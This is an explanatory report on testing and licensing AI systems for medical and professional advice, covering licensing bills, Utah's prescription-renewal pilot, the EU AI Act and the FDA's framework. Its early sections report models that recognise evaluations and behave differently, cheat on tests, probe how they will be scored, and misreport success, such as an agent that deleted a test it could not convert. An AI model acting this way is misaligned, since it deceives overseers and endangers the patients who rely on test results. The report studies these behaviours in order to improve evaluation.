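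According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic directly weakened internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The effect evidently varies between models and kinds of test, so a result for one system may not hold for another. Almost all of this evidence concerns safety and honesty, and researchers have done little to measure how much recognising a test affects the quality of medical or legal advice.

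### Cheating for a score

A system can also raise its score by cheating, which METR (2026), an independent evaluator, defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In some evaluations, AI agents have tried to find out how their work would be scored.

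METR warns that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how it treats the model's cheating. Suppose a system passes 80 of 100 tasks but cheats on 15 of those 80. Its score is 80% if cheating counts as a pass, 65% if it counts as a failure, and 76% (65 out of 85) if the tester drops those tasks. The 65% may be too low, because the system might have been able to solve some of the 15 without cheating. But it is the only one of the three that gives the share of all 100 tasks the system passed without cheating, so a buyer should ask for it.

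Cheating rates can differ a lot between models, even those from the same developer. On an unfinished benchmark that peralice helped to build, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, while Claude Opus 5.5, which had the next lowest rate, cheated about 30% of the time. A company that switches between two models from its usual supplier could therefore get a very different product. A low rate is also reliable only if the model can't tell that it is being tested for cheating. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the benchmark's tasks, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task from another benchmark that wasn't designed to catch cheating.

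Testers need to read the record of how a system reached its answers, or have software read it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, used an AI monitor to do this in its cybersecurity tests. It treats the resulting counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. Asking the system is a poor substitute for reading the record. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models broke the rules and that, when asked afterwards, they said this was wrong less than half the time.

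### Making tests resemble real use

The most direct way to make a test harder to recognise is to use realistic input. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rewrite the last reply in real conversations, it classified 5.1% of the results as evaluations, almost the same rate as for real use. Realism is harder to achieve when the system uses tools, because a test can't let an unreleased system send real emails or change real data. The researchers used a second AI model to imitate the tools' responses in coding tasks. At first, a model asked to pick the real record out of a pair chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitator the original conversation, the code and examples of past responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

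A realistic test can still forecast poorly. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Over all 20 kinds, though, it was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

Outsiders rarely have access to a developer's user conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested the method on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to support a claim that dangerous advice occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 calls, since the true rate could be about 1 in 900. Errors were about 37 times larger for failures involving tools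 and long tasks than for other failures. A hospital or advice line can improve on public data by using recordings of its own calls, if callers have consented.

Test cases should also match real work in length and variety. OpenAI built tests from incidents where a model misbehaved on long tasks, and reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use. The company running the telephone assistant could turn each serious mistake into a new test case. It should hide some of these cases from the people who adjust the product, so that a better score doesn't just reflect changes made to pass those particular cases.

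The final check is to compare test results with a random sample of real work. Some of this is possible without the developer's help. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one it could not convert.

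For the telephone assistant, nurses could grade test calls and real calls against the same rubric, without knowing which were which. Suppose they approve the advice in 95% of 500 test calls and 91% of 500 real ones, a gap of four percentage points with a margin of error of about three. Real callers may be harder to help than actors, or the assistant may behave differently on the public line. To find out, the company could have its actors call the public number unannounced with the same rehearsed illnesses, after making sure that nobody will send an ambulance. If the actors still get good advice 95% of the time, the callers probably account for the gap. If that falls to 91%, the company should look for a difference between the tested system and the one answering the phone, or for something in the original test calls that revealed they were tests.

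## Proposals to license AI systems like professionals

A company that has run all these checks on its telephone assistant is still judging its own product. In medicine, a public authority assesses doctors and licenses them. Several recent proposals would extend licensing to AI, and the most detailed concern medicine in the United States.

A licence is legal permission to do work that the law otherwise forbids. It usually comes with entry requirements, a period of supervised practice, a limited scope, a renewal date, a way to discipline the holder, and rules on who is liable for harm. A licence for the telephone assistant might require test calls and then six months with a nurse listening in. It might cover only adults with minor illnesses, last one year, let a regulator suspend the service, and make the company pay when bad advice injures a caller.

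Product approval, by contrast, allows a company to sell a product for a stated use. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow tasks (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*). A certificate from a private body shows that the holder met that body's standard, but gives no legal permission. American specialist boards certify cardiologists, for example, but any licensed doctor may legally treat heart disease.

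Product approval fits general-purpose models poorly. One model can interpret scans, suggest doses and answer patients' questions, and each of these would be a separate stated use. The finished product may also combine one company's model, a second company's fine-tuning and a third company's plug-ins, making it unclear who is responsible for the result.

### Three versions of a licence

In November 2025, Bressman and colleagues proposed in JAMA Internal Medicine that AI be licensed much as states license nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often practise under supervision. The developer would get a licence for the base model, according to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?*. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the model would first take "AI national board examinations" and then complete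 an AI "residency" in an accredited health system. Each hospital would decide which of the licensed functions to allow, and could switch the model off if its results fell below a threshold.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more demanding version in JAMA in April 2026. IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) describes the systems it covers as agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. To work there, an AI system would have to match or beat the median score of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then have to treat a set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing its cases, before it got a licence. The licence would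 cover certain tasks in that clinic for one or two years at a time. For example, it could let the system question patients and suggest what to do next, but require a clinician's involvement in any prescription.

The exam would probably be the easiest part, because the leading models far outscored the average student on Japan's medical exam. However, the first step of the US exam has reported only a pass or fail since 2022, so the exam's owners would have to supply the median score. Most of the evidence of competence would have to come from the supervised period, and the proposal leaves the benchmarks to be set later with training and specialty bodies.

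The third version is already a draft law. *The AI Medical Services Act*, written by the Cicero Institute, a think tank, in January 2026 as a model for US states, would license the company that runs the service. The institute revised it in August as the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). The *Clinical AI Services Act* from ALEC, a group that circulates model bills among state legislators, is similar and includes an advisory board. The last column below describes the January text.

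| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Cicero Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence covers | A base model | A system in a particular setting | A company |
| Entry | Tests of defined competencies | Median human score on medical exams | Insurance, bonding, safety and reporting requirements |
| Supervised practice | Pilot in an accredited health system | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases | Provisional licence for up to two years |
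| After that | Annual retests | Renewal every one or two years | Full licence if the system meets published safety benchmarks |
| Regulator | Ideally a new federal board, with roles for the FDA and state medical boards | A new federal office | A new state board |
| Liability | Clinician and institution for riskier functions, developer for more autonomous ones | Institution that uses the system carries "real responsibility" | Company, with a cap on some damages during the provisional period |

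The Cicero bill is much easier on applicants than the other two. If the board doesn't decide within 90 days, or 120 if the application needs an ethics review, the applicant automatically gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days and only has to swear that it meets the minimum requirements. Provisional licences can cover fully autonomous services, so a system could treat patients before any outsider had examined the evidence. Any rule that materially restricts what AI services may do would need a two-thirds vote of the board's eleven members, only one of whom has to be a physician. However, companies would have to keep a copy of every version of their system for two years so that investigators could replay a disputed consultation, a safeguard that could be added to the other two bills.

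Bressman's and Bergman's proposals differ most on what should be licensed. Bergman told Penn LDI that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer", meaning in the finished service that patients use. The evidence favours him, since Epic's sepsis model performed much worse in a Michigan hospital than its maker had reported. Bressman and colleagues partly address this problem by having each hospital vet the model locally, but a telephone line that serves the public directly has no hospital to vet it.

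### How far the comparison with doctors holds

AI systems differ from doctors in several of the respects that make licensing work. The case for licensing AI depends on the analogy between them, so licences may not protect patients from bad AI even though they protect patients reasonably well from bad doctors.

A doctor's licence covers one person, who can see only so many patients. A family doctor who gave dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 consultations and held 4,000 a year would endanger four patients a year. An AI system with the same error rate and a million consultations a year would endanger 1,000. Because a single licensing decision for the system would put 250 times as many people at risk, it should rest on far more evidence than an exam and a few hundred supervised cases. Scale can also make patterns of error easier to detect. The doctor's errors would be months apart and might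 never form a visible pattern, whereas the system would make almost three a day, and a regulator with access to its records could find the pattern within weeks.

Doctors also make different mistakes from one another. If 1,000 clinics each have their own doctor, and each doctor has a 1% chance of misunderstanding a new drug warning, about ten clinics will give bad advice, and a pharmacist or another doctor may notice. If all 1,000 clinics instead use the same AI system, with the same 1% chance of misunderstanding the warning, the expected number giving bad advice is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none do and a 1% chance that all do. If they all do, patients who seek a second opinion at another clinic will hear the same mistake. Licensing exams for doctors don't have to guard against this because a doctor doesn't work in 1,000 places.

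Discipline works on doctors partly because they have careers, incomes and reputations to lose. A model has none of these, so regulators have to penalise the company. Bressman and colleagues would let regulators order a patch or extra safeguards, put a system on probation, suspend or revoke its licence, and list it in a public database. A regulator might hesitate to suspend a system if hundreds of clinics without doctors relied on it, because their patients would be left with no care. The Cicero bill requires companies to plan for winding down their service. The rules would also have to stop a developer from renaming a suspended model and applying again.

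The analogy is weakest for skills that an exam doesn't test. A US medical licence covers nearly all of medicine, and the law largely relies on psychiatrists not to attempt heart surgery. This is reasonable because doctors' abilities tend to go together and doctors usually know their limits. But the models that did well on Japan's medical exam still mixed up left and right on X-rays. Bressman's and Bergman's proposals both address this by limiting the licence to particular functions, which is probably their best feature. "Interpreting images" may still be too broad a function, though, if a system reads fractures well and tumours badly.

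Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) are more favourable to the analogy in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, the editorial that accompanied Bressman's article. They point out that these models are probabilistic, so they can make mistakes that resemble a person's lapses in knowledge or judgement. This is a fair description of a single error, but it doesn't address the same error in 1,000 clinics. Rittenberg and colleagues call the proposal "a clever thought experiment" and welcome its flexibility, but they also list questions it leaves open, including who is liable, how a regulator would assess a model's particular dangers before use, and whether anybody could assemble the necessary expertise.

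### Who opposes licensing AI

The American Medical Association has adopted a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. In June its members had already voted for policies that would keep AI under physicians' oversight, as Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reports. A licensed physician owes patients professional duties and is personally accountable for breaching them, whereas software can neither owe these duties nor be held accountable. This objection doesn't depend on who makes it, though doctors have an obvious interest in the outcome, and the Cicero bill contains a clause against using regulation to protect any profession's market share.

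*State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems* is a letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards from the consumer group Public Citizen and ten other organisations. They want a licensed clinician to remain responsible for every diagnosis and prescription, and to look properly at each patient's circumstances. They warn that busy clinicians will approve whatever the AI recommends, that patients may be unable to get the records they need to prove harm, and that terms such as "AI doctor" mislead people. They say there is little independent evidence that these systems are safe in real prescribing.

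Licensing the company and requiring it to carry insurance would address part of the objection about accountability. The objection about evidence would remain, because it applies whether the permission is called a license or something else.

Public Citizen and Emanuel both doubt that a doctor's signature adds much safety, but draw opposite conclusions. Public Citizen wants medical boards to require records of when clinicians intervene or override the AI, so that clinicians actually review its output. Emanuel and his co-authors expect that AI alone will be better for some tasks, and Axios quotes their forecast that it will likely be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030. Public Citizen's proposed records would help settle the disagreement by showing how often reviewers correct the AI's errors and how often they overturn its good decisions.

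State medical boards, which license doctors, haven't settled on a position. The Federation of State Medical Boards has set up a working group to draft recommendations, especially on AI that acts with little or no physician supervision.

### Utah's prescription pilot

The nearest thing to a working licence is in Utah, where an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law don't technically allow this, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah says it has not licensed anyone. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the relevant professional regulator can together waive a rule for one company for up to 12 months, then extend the waiver twice.

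The system may renew about 190 common medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. Patients prove their identity and photograph their medicine's label, which the system checks against a prescription database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in the patient's health. It has to pass complicated or contradictory cases to a physician.

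Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study. Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence about renewals, because an urgent-care doctor has to work out what is wrong, while a renewal depends on noticing what has changed since another doctor prescribed the drug. Outside clinicians reviewed the proposal, and the state removed several riskier drugs on their advice.

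The pilot has three phases:

- In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy.
- In the second, the system sends renewals directly and physicians check cases soon afterwards.
- In the third, physicians check a random sample.

At first, Doctronic could apply to enter the second phase after 250 renewals in total, which is little more than one per drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that each group of medicines now needs its own 250, and that the office still has to approve the move. This is a real improvement, but 250 renewals without a dangerous error would only rule out an error rate above about 1.2% for that group.

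Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 28% it escalated the case, and physicians thought this was right 69% of the time and too cautious the rest. If those rates apply to every case, the system and the physicians agreed on

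0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69% ≈ 85%

of all cases, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.61. That is much better than chance, and better than the agreement between the doctors who looked for errors in Penda Health's notes. But Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, they could see what the system had recommended, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review.

The results also include a higher figure of 97%, which is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician reviewed a case when the first didn't approve the renewal and asked for more information. Nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved, some of which would presumably have failed a second review, so the procedure could only raise the score. Both physicians also relied on the information that the AI had gathered, and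 might not have known if it had failed to ask about something important.

The choice between the 91% and 97% figures could decide whether a system advances. In newer pilots, Utah lets AI start certain treatments, such as creams for mild acne. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription at first, and the company can apply for lighter review only after at least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops over hundreds of cases. That rule doesn't apply to Doctronic, but its system would meet the agreement threshold only if the 97% figure were used. A regulator therefore has to choose the counting method before seeing the results.

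Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals in response to cases where physicians found it too cautious. This would save patients some trouble but would probably also let through more renewals that a physician would have stopped. The results so far predate any such tuning, so the 250 cases should start again after it.

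About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate risks at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards would protect typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

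### The dispute over the pilot

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every renewal, because a dose may need changing or a new drug may interact with the old one. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That answers the board's concern well, but only for the first phase. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

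The underlying disagreement is about what to compare the system with. The board compares it with a doctor who reassesses the patient each time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares it with how renewals often happen, when a covering clinician works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Most states also let pharmacists give emergency refills from dispensing records alone. The state's comparison is more relevant to whether patients would be worse off, but the office acknowledges that precise national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited. A trial with a clinician-only group would supply such data.

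In the memorandum, the office also considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full health record, which might reveal failing kidneys or a new pregnancy. It concluded that the company should encourage patients to share their records but need not require it, partly because the list of permitted drugs already leaves out those that need routine laboratory tests. That reason doesn't hold for at least four drugs on the list, three that prevent blood clots and one for high blood pressure, because the office recommended requiring recent laboratory results for them. The office also recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and Doctronic's list no longer includes it.

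Liability has been just as difficult. Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the disclaimer and exempting renewals from the cap. It now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance or self-insure.

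The office also says that a physician is accountable for every renewal, because a physician's name is on it. But under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber if the physician has no direct contact with the patient or with other clinicians. An injured patient can still sue. In the later phases, though, many prescriptions would carry the name of a physician who never saw the case and whose licence was not at risk.

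Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and continuing past that date required a new decision by the office. The pilot has most parts of a licence, including supervised practice, a narrow scope, a time limit and a regulator that can end it at any time. At the start, it lacked an entry test that someone outside the company had designed and marked.

### Who could act as examiner

Several kinds of organisation could set and mark such a test. Exam bodies such as NBME have secret questions and decades of results from human candidates, but they don't run clinics. Teaching hospitals can supervise a system with real patients, though they may want to buy it or have a stake in its success. A government regulator can demand records and shut down a service, but may struggle to hire people who understand the technology. Private auditors may have the skills, but they depend on clients for their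 income.

Utah is phasing in outside review. New proposals will go to third-party evaluators that the office has approved, and companies can suggest safety benchmarks but can't set them. Bergman proposes that Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, fund it with developer fees, and make its certification binding on the states.

Doctors pay for their own licensing exams, but if AI developers did the same, their examiners could have a stronger financial reason to pass them. An exam body with 100,000 candidates loses almost nothing by failing one of them, but an auditor with five AI companies as clients could lose a fifth of its income by failing one, and the other four would notice. The incentive is strongest when a company can choose its examiner and look for a more lenient one. A regulator can weaken it by collecting a fixed fee in advance, assigning the examiner itself, and publishing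 failures as well as passes.

The examiner also needs to control the evidence. If the company picks the cases, supplies the reviewers or knows when the inspection is, an honest examiner can still reach the wrong verdict. In 2010 French regulators found that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. The German firm TÜV Rheinland, which the manufacturer paid, had certified its quality system for years. TÜV Rheinland announced its inspections in advance, and the manufacturer hid the evidence. EU law now requires unannounced inspections of the makers of such devices. The equivalent for the telephone assistant would be unannounced test calls to the public line.

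### Self-assessment and outside assessment in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a company can sell a high-risk system. The type of system determines who does the check.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
| --- | --- |
| Most listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams | The company itself |
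| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The company if it has fully applied the official technical standards, otherwise an outside body |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment, including most diagnostic software | An outside body, as part of the product's existing assessment |

The outside assessors are called notified bodies. National authorities designate them, and they must be independent of the companies they assess, but a company usually chooses and pays its own assessor. TÜV Rheinland was acting as a notified body when it certified Poly Implant Prothèse.

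The telephone assistant could fall into two of these groups. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, which on its own would require self-assessment. But software that gives individual patients medical advice often also counts as a medical device, in which case a notified body usually has to assess it. A chatbot that gives the public tax or legal advice is on neither list. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not AI that advises the people who appear before them. Such a chatbot generally has to tell users that it is AI, but nobody has to check the quality of its advice.

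Even for high-risk systems, the assessment requires the company to document its risk management, its data, its arrangements for human oversight and the system's accuracy, but it doesn't include a professional exam. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without specifying a number or a human comparator, so a system could pass without anyone comparing it with a professional such as a nurse.

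The Act originally set these rules to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Companies planning to sell in Europe should check which dates are in force before booking a notified body.

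## What a standard for AI expertise would need to measure

A standard for AI expertise would have to set a required level of accuracy and a human comparator, both of which the EU's AI Act leaves out. It would also have to specify which abilities to test, how much evidence is needed, and which changes call for a new test. The fullest outline so far is the FDA's discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, published on 18 August 2026.

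FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a request for early feedback, not guidance or policy, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to act on the ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be years away. For earlier kinds of AI, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years after that. In the meantime, the agency set expectations through its decisions on individual products.

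Testers usually check ordinary software by trying a representative sample of inputs and examining the outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency thinks the range of possible inputs to generative AI may be too large for this method. The FDA therefore borrows from medical training, since nobody tests a doctor on every possible patient either. It would test a set of core abilities, then confirm them in practice. The test would cover the finished product that people use, not just the underlying model.

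### The risk grid

How much evidence a product needs would depend on its place on a grid with two axes. One is how independently the product acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong answer. The telephone assistant could sit at any of the four levels of independence:

| Level of independence | A version of the telephone assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Gives information without directing action | Lists common causes of chest pain |
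| Directs action | Tells the caller to go to an emergency department |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Orders an ambulance once a nurse approves |
| Acts alone | Orders the ambulance itself |

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the agency's examples of risk levels. Among systems that only give advice, suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash is low risk, while advising on whether chest pain needs an emergency department is high risk. Among systems that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

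The FDA would judge how directive a product is by what it does, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower its level. A conversation that starts with general information can become directive by the tenth reply. Products for patients might rank higher than the same products for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. Sending too many people to hospital and sending too few would both count as harms.

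*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) says the grid mirrors ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. But independence is only a rough proxy for probability. Suppose a supervised system is wrong once in 100 cases and the supervisor catches nine errors in ten. One patient in 1,000 is then exposed to an error. An unsupervised system that is wrong once in 10,000 cases exposes a tenth as many patients, yet it ranks higher on the grid. The grid is therefore a reasonable guide to how much evidence to demand, but it poorly reflects how dangerous a product is once that evidence has been collected.

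The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, without which two companies could place the same product differently. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, also objects to treating products for patients as riskier by default, arguing that the risk depends on what stands between the output and the action. That objection is fair for a tool that helps someone prepare questions for next week's appointment, but the default would be right for the telephone assistant because nothing stands between its output and the action.

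### The ten abilities

The FDA proposes ten elements for what it calls benchmarking, meaning tests that don't involve real care. A company would use the ones relevant to its product. The right-hand column applies them to the telephone assistant.

| Element | What the tests would probe | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising danger | Time taken to escalate, false reassurance, too much or too little urgency | A mild headache becomes sudden and severe during the call |
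| Staying within scope | Manipulation, hidden instructions, gradual drift, needless refusals | A caller pleads for antibiotics |
| Calibration and deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | A caller asks about a treatment on which guidelines differ |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients | A pregnant woman asks about ibuprofen |
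| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early | The actor mentions breathlessness only if asked |
| Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, units, implausible values | A parent gives a toddler's weight in pounds |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, pressure on the patient, excessive trust in the machine | The caller repeats the advice in their own words |
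| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, order of facts, long conversations | The same illness in five wordings |
| Subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy | One script in several accents |
| Acting safely with tools | Planning within limits, noticing tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps | The ambulance booking system returns an error |

These ten items cover far more than a licensing exam does, and the ones on deferral, robustness and information gathering match weaknesses that studies have found in real systems. They don't cover whether a system behaves the same when it detects a test. Evaluators could check this by making unannounced calls to the public line.

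The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" and wants tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs more urgent care. Most of the ten elements already are tasks of that kind, so the dispute is partly about the label. But a buyer who hears that a product "passed a competency assessment" may assume that it can handle related work that nobody tested, as people reasonably assume of a doctor. A certificate that lists the tasks and callers covered would avoid this misunderstanding.

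Under the approach in the FDA's paper, a company would set its methods, rubrics and pass marks before testing, and would use judges who are independent of both the company and the model's developer. An AI judge would have to be just as independent. Innolitics takes this to mean that AI judges are acceptable, but the paper sets no expectations, so it doesn't establish that. Innolitics' own suggestion, to check the AI judge against cases that people have graded, is sound.

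Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that outside bodies might run the tests or maintain the question sets. If every company used the same test, reviewers could compare products directly, which they can't do when each company writes its own. But a shared test would also give more companies a reason to optimize for the same questions. The FDA names contamination and saturation as problems with public benchmarks, so the outside body would need to keep most cases private and replace them often.

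### Confirmation in practice

After benchmarking would come clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five methods, in rising order of rigour and of patients' exposure to the product:

1. Running the product on real patients' past data.
2. Shadow deployment on live cases.
3. Conversations with trained actors.
4. Clinicians' review of its work on real cases, with or without blinding.
5. A prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

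This order of methods suits a product that reads scans or notes. It suits the telephone assistant less well, because none of the methods before conversations with actors would test the questions it asks, and only a prospective study could show whether callers follow its advice.

The FDA says that not every product would need a prospective study. A tool that drafts letters for a doctor to check probably wouldn't need one. The case for exempting a product that advises the public on its own is much weaker, because people using the models in the Oxford study did not do well, even though the models did well on the full scenarios.

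### Files on foundation models

Most of these products will run on a model that another company built. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, and that device makers could cite it, with permission, when they apply for approval. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists possible contents for these filings, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for subgroups of patients, and commitments about updates.

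Having a file wouldn't mean the model was approved for any use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product works. The main gain would be less duplication, since the developer of a model used in 40 products could answer the agency's questions once instead of 40 times. The commitments about updates may matter most to the telephone company, because an unannounced change to the model could invalidate the company's test results.

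The weakness is that disclosure is voluntary. The FDA itself notes that developers have little incentive to disclose, and those with poor results for some groups of patients have the least. The agency could create an incentive by asking device makers for more testing when their supplier has filed nothing, which would give them a reason to prefer suppliers that file.

### Choosing the comparator

For products whose outputs have no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing them with the consensus of a qualified panel or with "a median clinician in practice". A standard could also compare them with a specialist, current practice, or no service at all, and the choice of comparison can determine the result.

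Suppose the telephone assistant sends 93% of callers with an emergency, and 10% of callers without one, to emergency care. All the figures below are invented.

| Comparator | Emergencies sent to emergency care | Other callers sent needlessly | Result for the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus panel with full records | 100% | 0% | Fails on both |
| Emergency doctor on the telephone | 96% | 6% | Fails on both |
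| Median nurse on the telephone | 91% | 12% | Passes on both |
| Current practice | 82% | 10% | Passes on emergencies, level on needless visits |
| No service | 60% | 5% | Passes on emergencies, fails on needless visits |

The panel gets a perfect score because its verdicts are used as the correct answers. No system can score higher, so a standard that compares systems with the panel has to state how far below that score a system may fall. A standard that uses a different comparator still needs a panel to decide which callers had an emergency.

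The row for current practice assumes that 70% of callers reach a nurse, while the rest give up waiting and decide for themselves:

0.70 × 91% + 0.30 × 60% ≈ 82%

A study that compares the assistant with a nurse leaves out the people who never reached a nurse, and they may be the ones the assistant would help most.

The last row shows why one measure isn't enough. If 20 callers in every 1,000 have an emergency, the assistant sends about 6.6 more of them to emergency care than would go without any service. It also sends 49 more people who don't need to go. Most people would probably accept about seven needless visits for each extra emergency caught, but the standard has to specify an acceptable ratio beforehand.

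Using the median as a benchmark also needs care. If five nurses catch 75%, 88%, 91%, 95% and 97% of emergencies, the median is 91%, but a caller with an emergency who gets a nurse at random has an 89.2% chance of the right advice, because one nurse is much worse than the rest. An assistant that catches 90% would do worse than the median nurse but slightly better than the service callers get now. If the company replaced only the two best nurses with it, callers would be worse off.

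When deciding whether to release a system, it is usually right to compare it with current practice, because that is what callers would otherwise have. The drawback is that this test is easiest to pass where care is worst. A system could pass in a town with no doctor, fail in a city, and then become the town's permanent substitute for a doctor. A standard can limit this risk by setting fixed minimum requirements that apply everywhere, such as recognising textbook emergencies. The comparison also has to be repeated as practice changes, for instance when the nurses start using AI themselves.

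### Pass marks, sample sizes and levels of evidence

The FDA would leave companies to set their pass marks in advance. Lenz, who advises device makers, points out that these marks should follow from a written account of what the product must do. She adds that the agency doesn't explain how to write one for a product whose output varies, and she thinks this question should have come before the ones about risk and testing. She is right at least about sample sizes, because nobody can calculate them without knowing how large a shortfall the standard tolerates.

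If the standard requires the assistant to be no more than a few percentage points worse than nurses at catching emergencies, the sample-size formula for comparing two rates in a trial also applies, with the tolerated gap in place of the difference. If both really catch 91% of emergencies, an 80% chance of showing that the assistant is within five points of the nurses requires about 510 emergencies in each group. A three-point gap requires about 1,430. If emergencies make up 2% of calls, the three-point test would need about 143,000 real calls in total, or nearly five months on a line that takes 1,000 a day. Simulated calls would be far quicker, which is one reason to do most of this work before release. The FDA accepts that some confirmation studies may be too small for the usual measures of effectiveness, and asks for advice on how large they should be.

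Covington notes that the agency also hasn't said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device. The Chamber fears that requirements would rise in abrupt steps. If a "moderate" product needed 300 test cases and a "severe" one 3,000, companies would try to word their product's purpose so that it fell just below the "severe" threshold.

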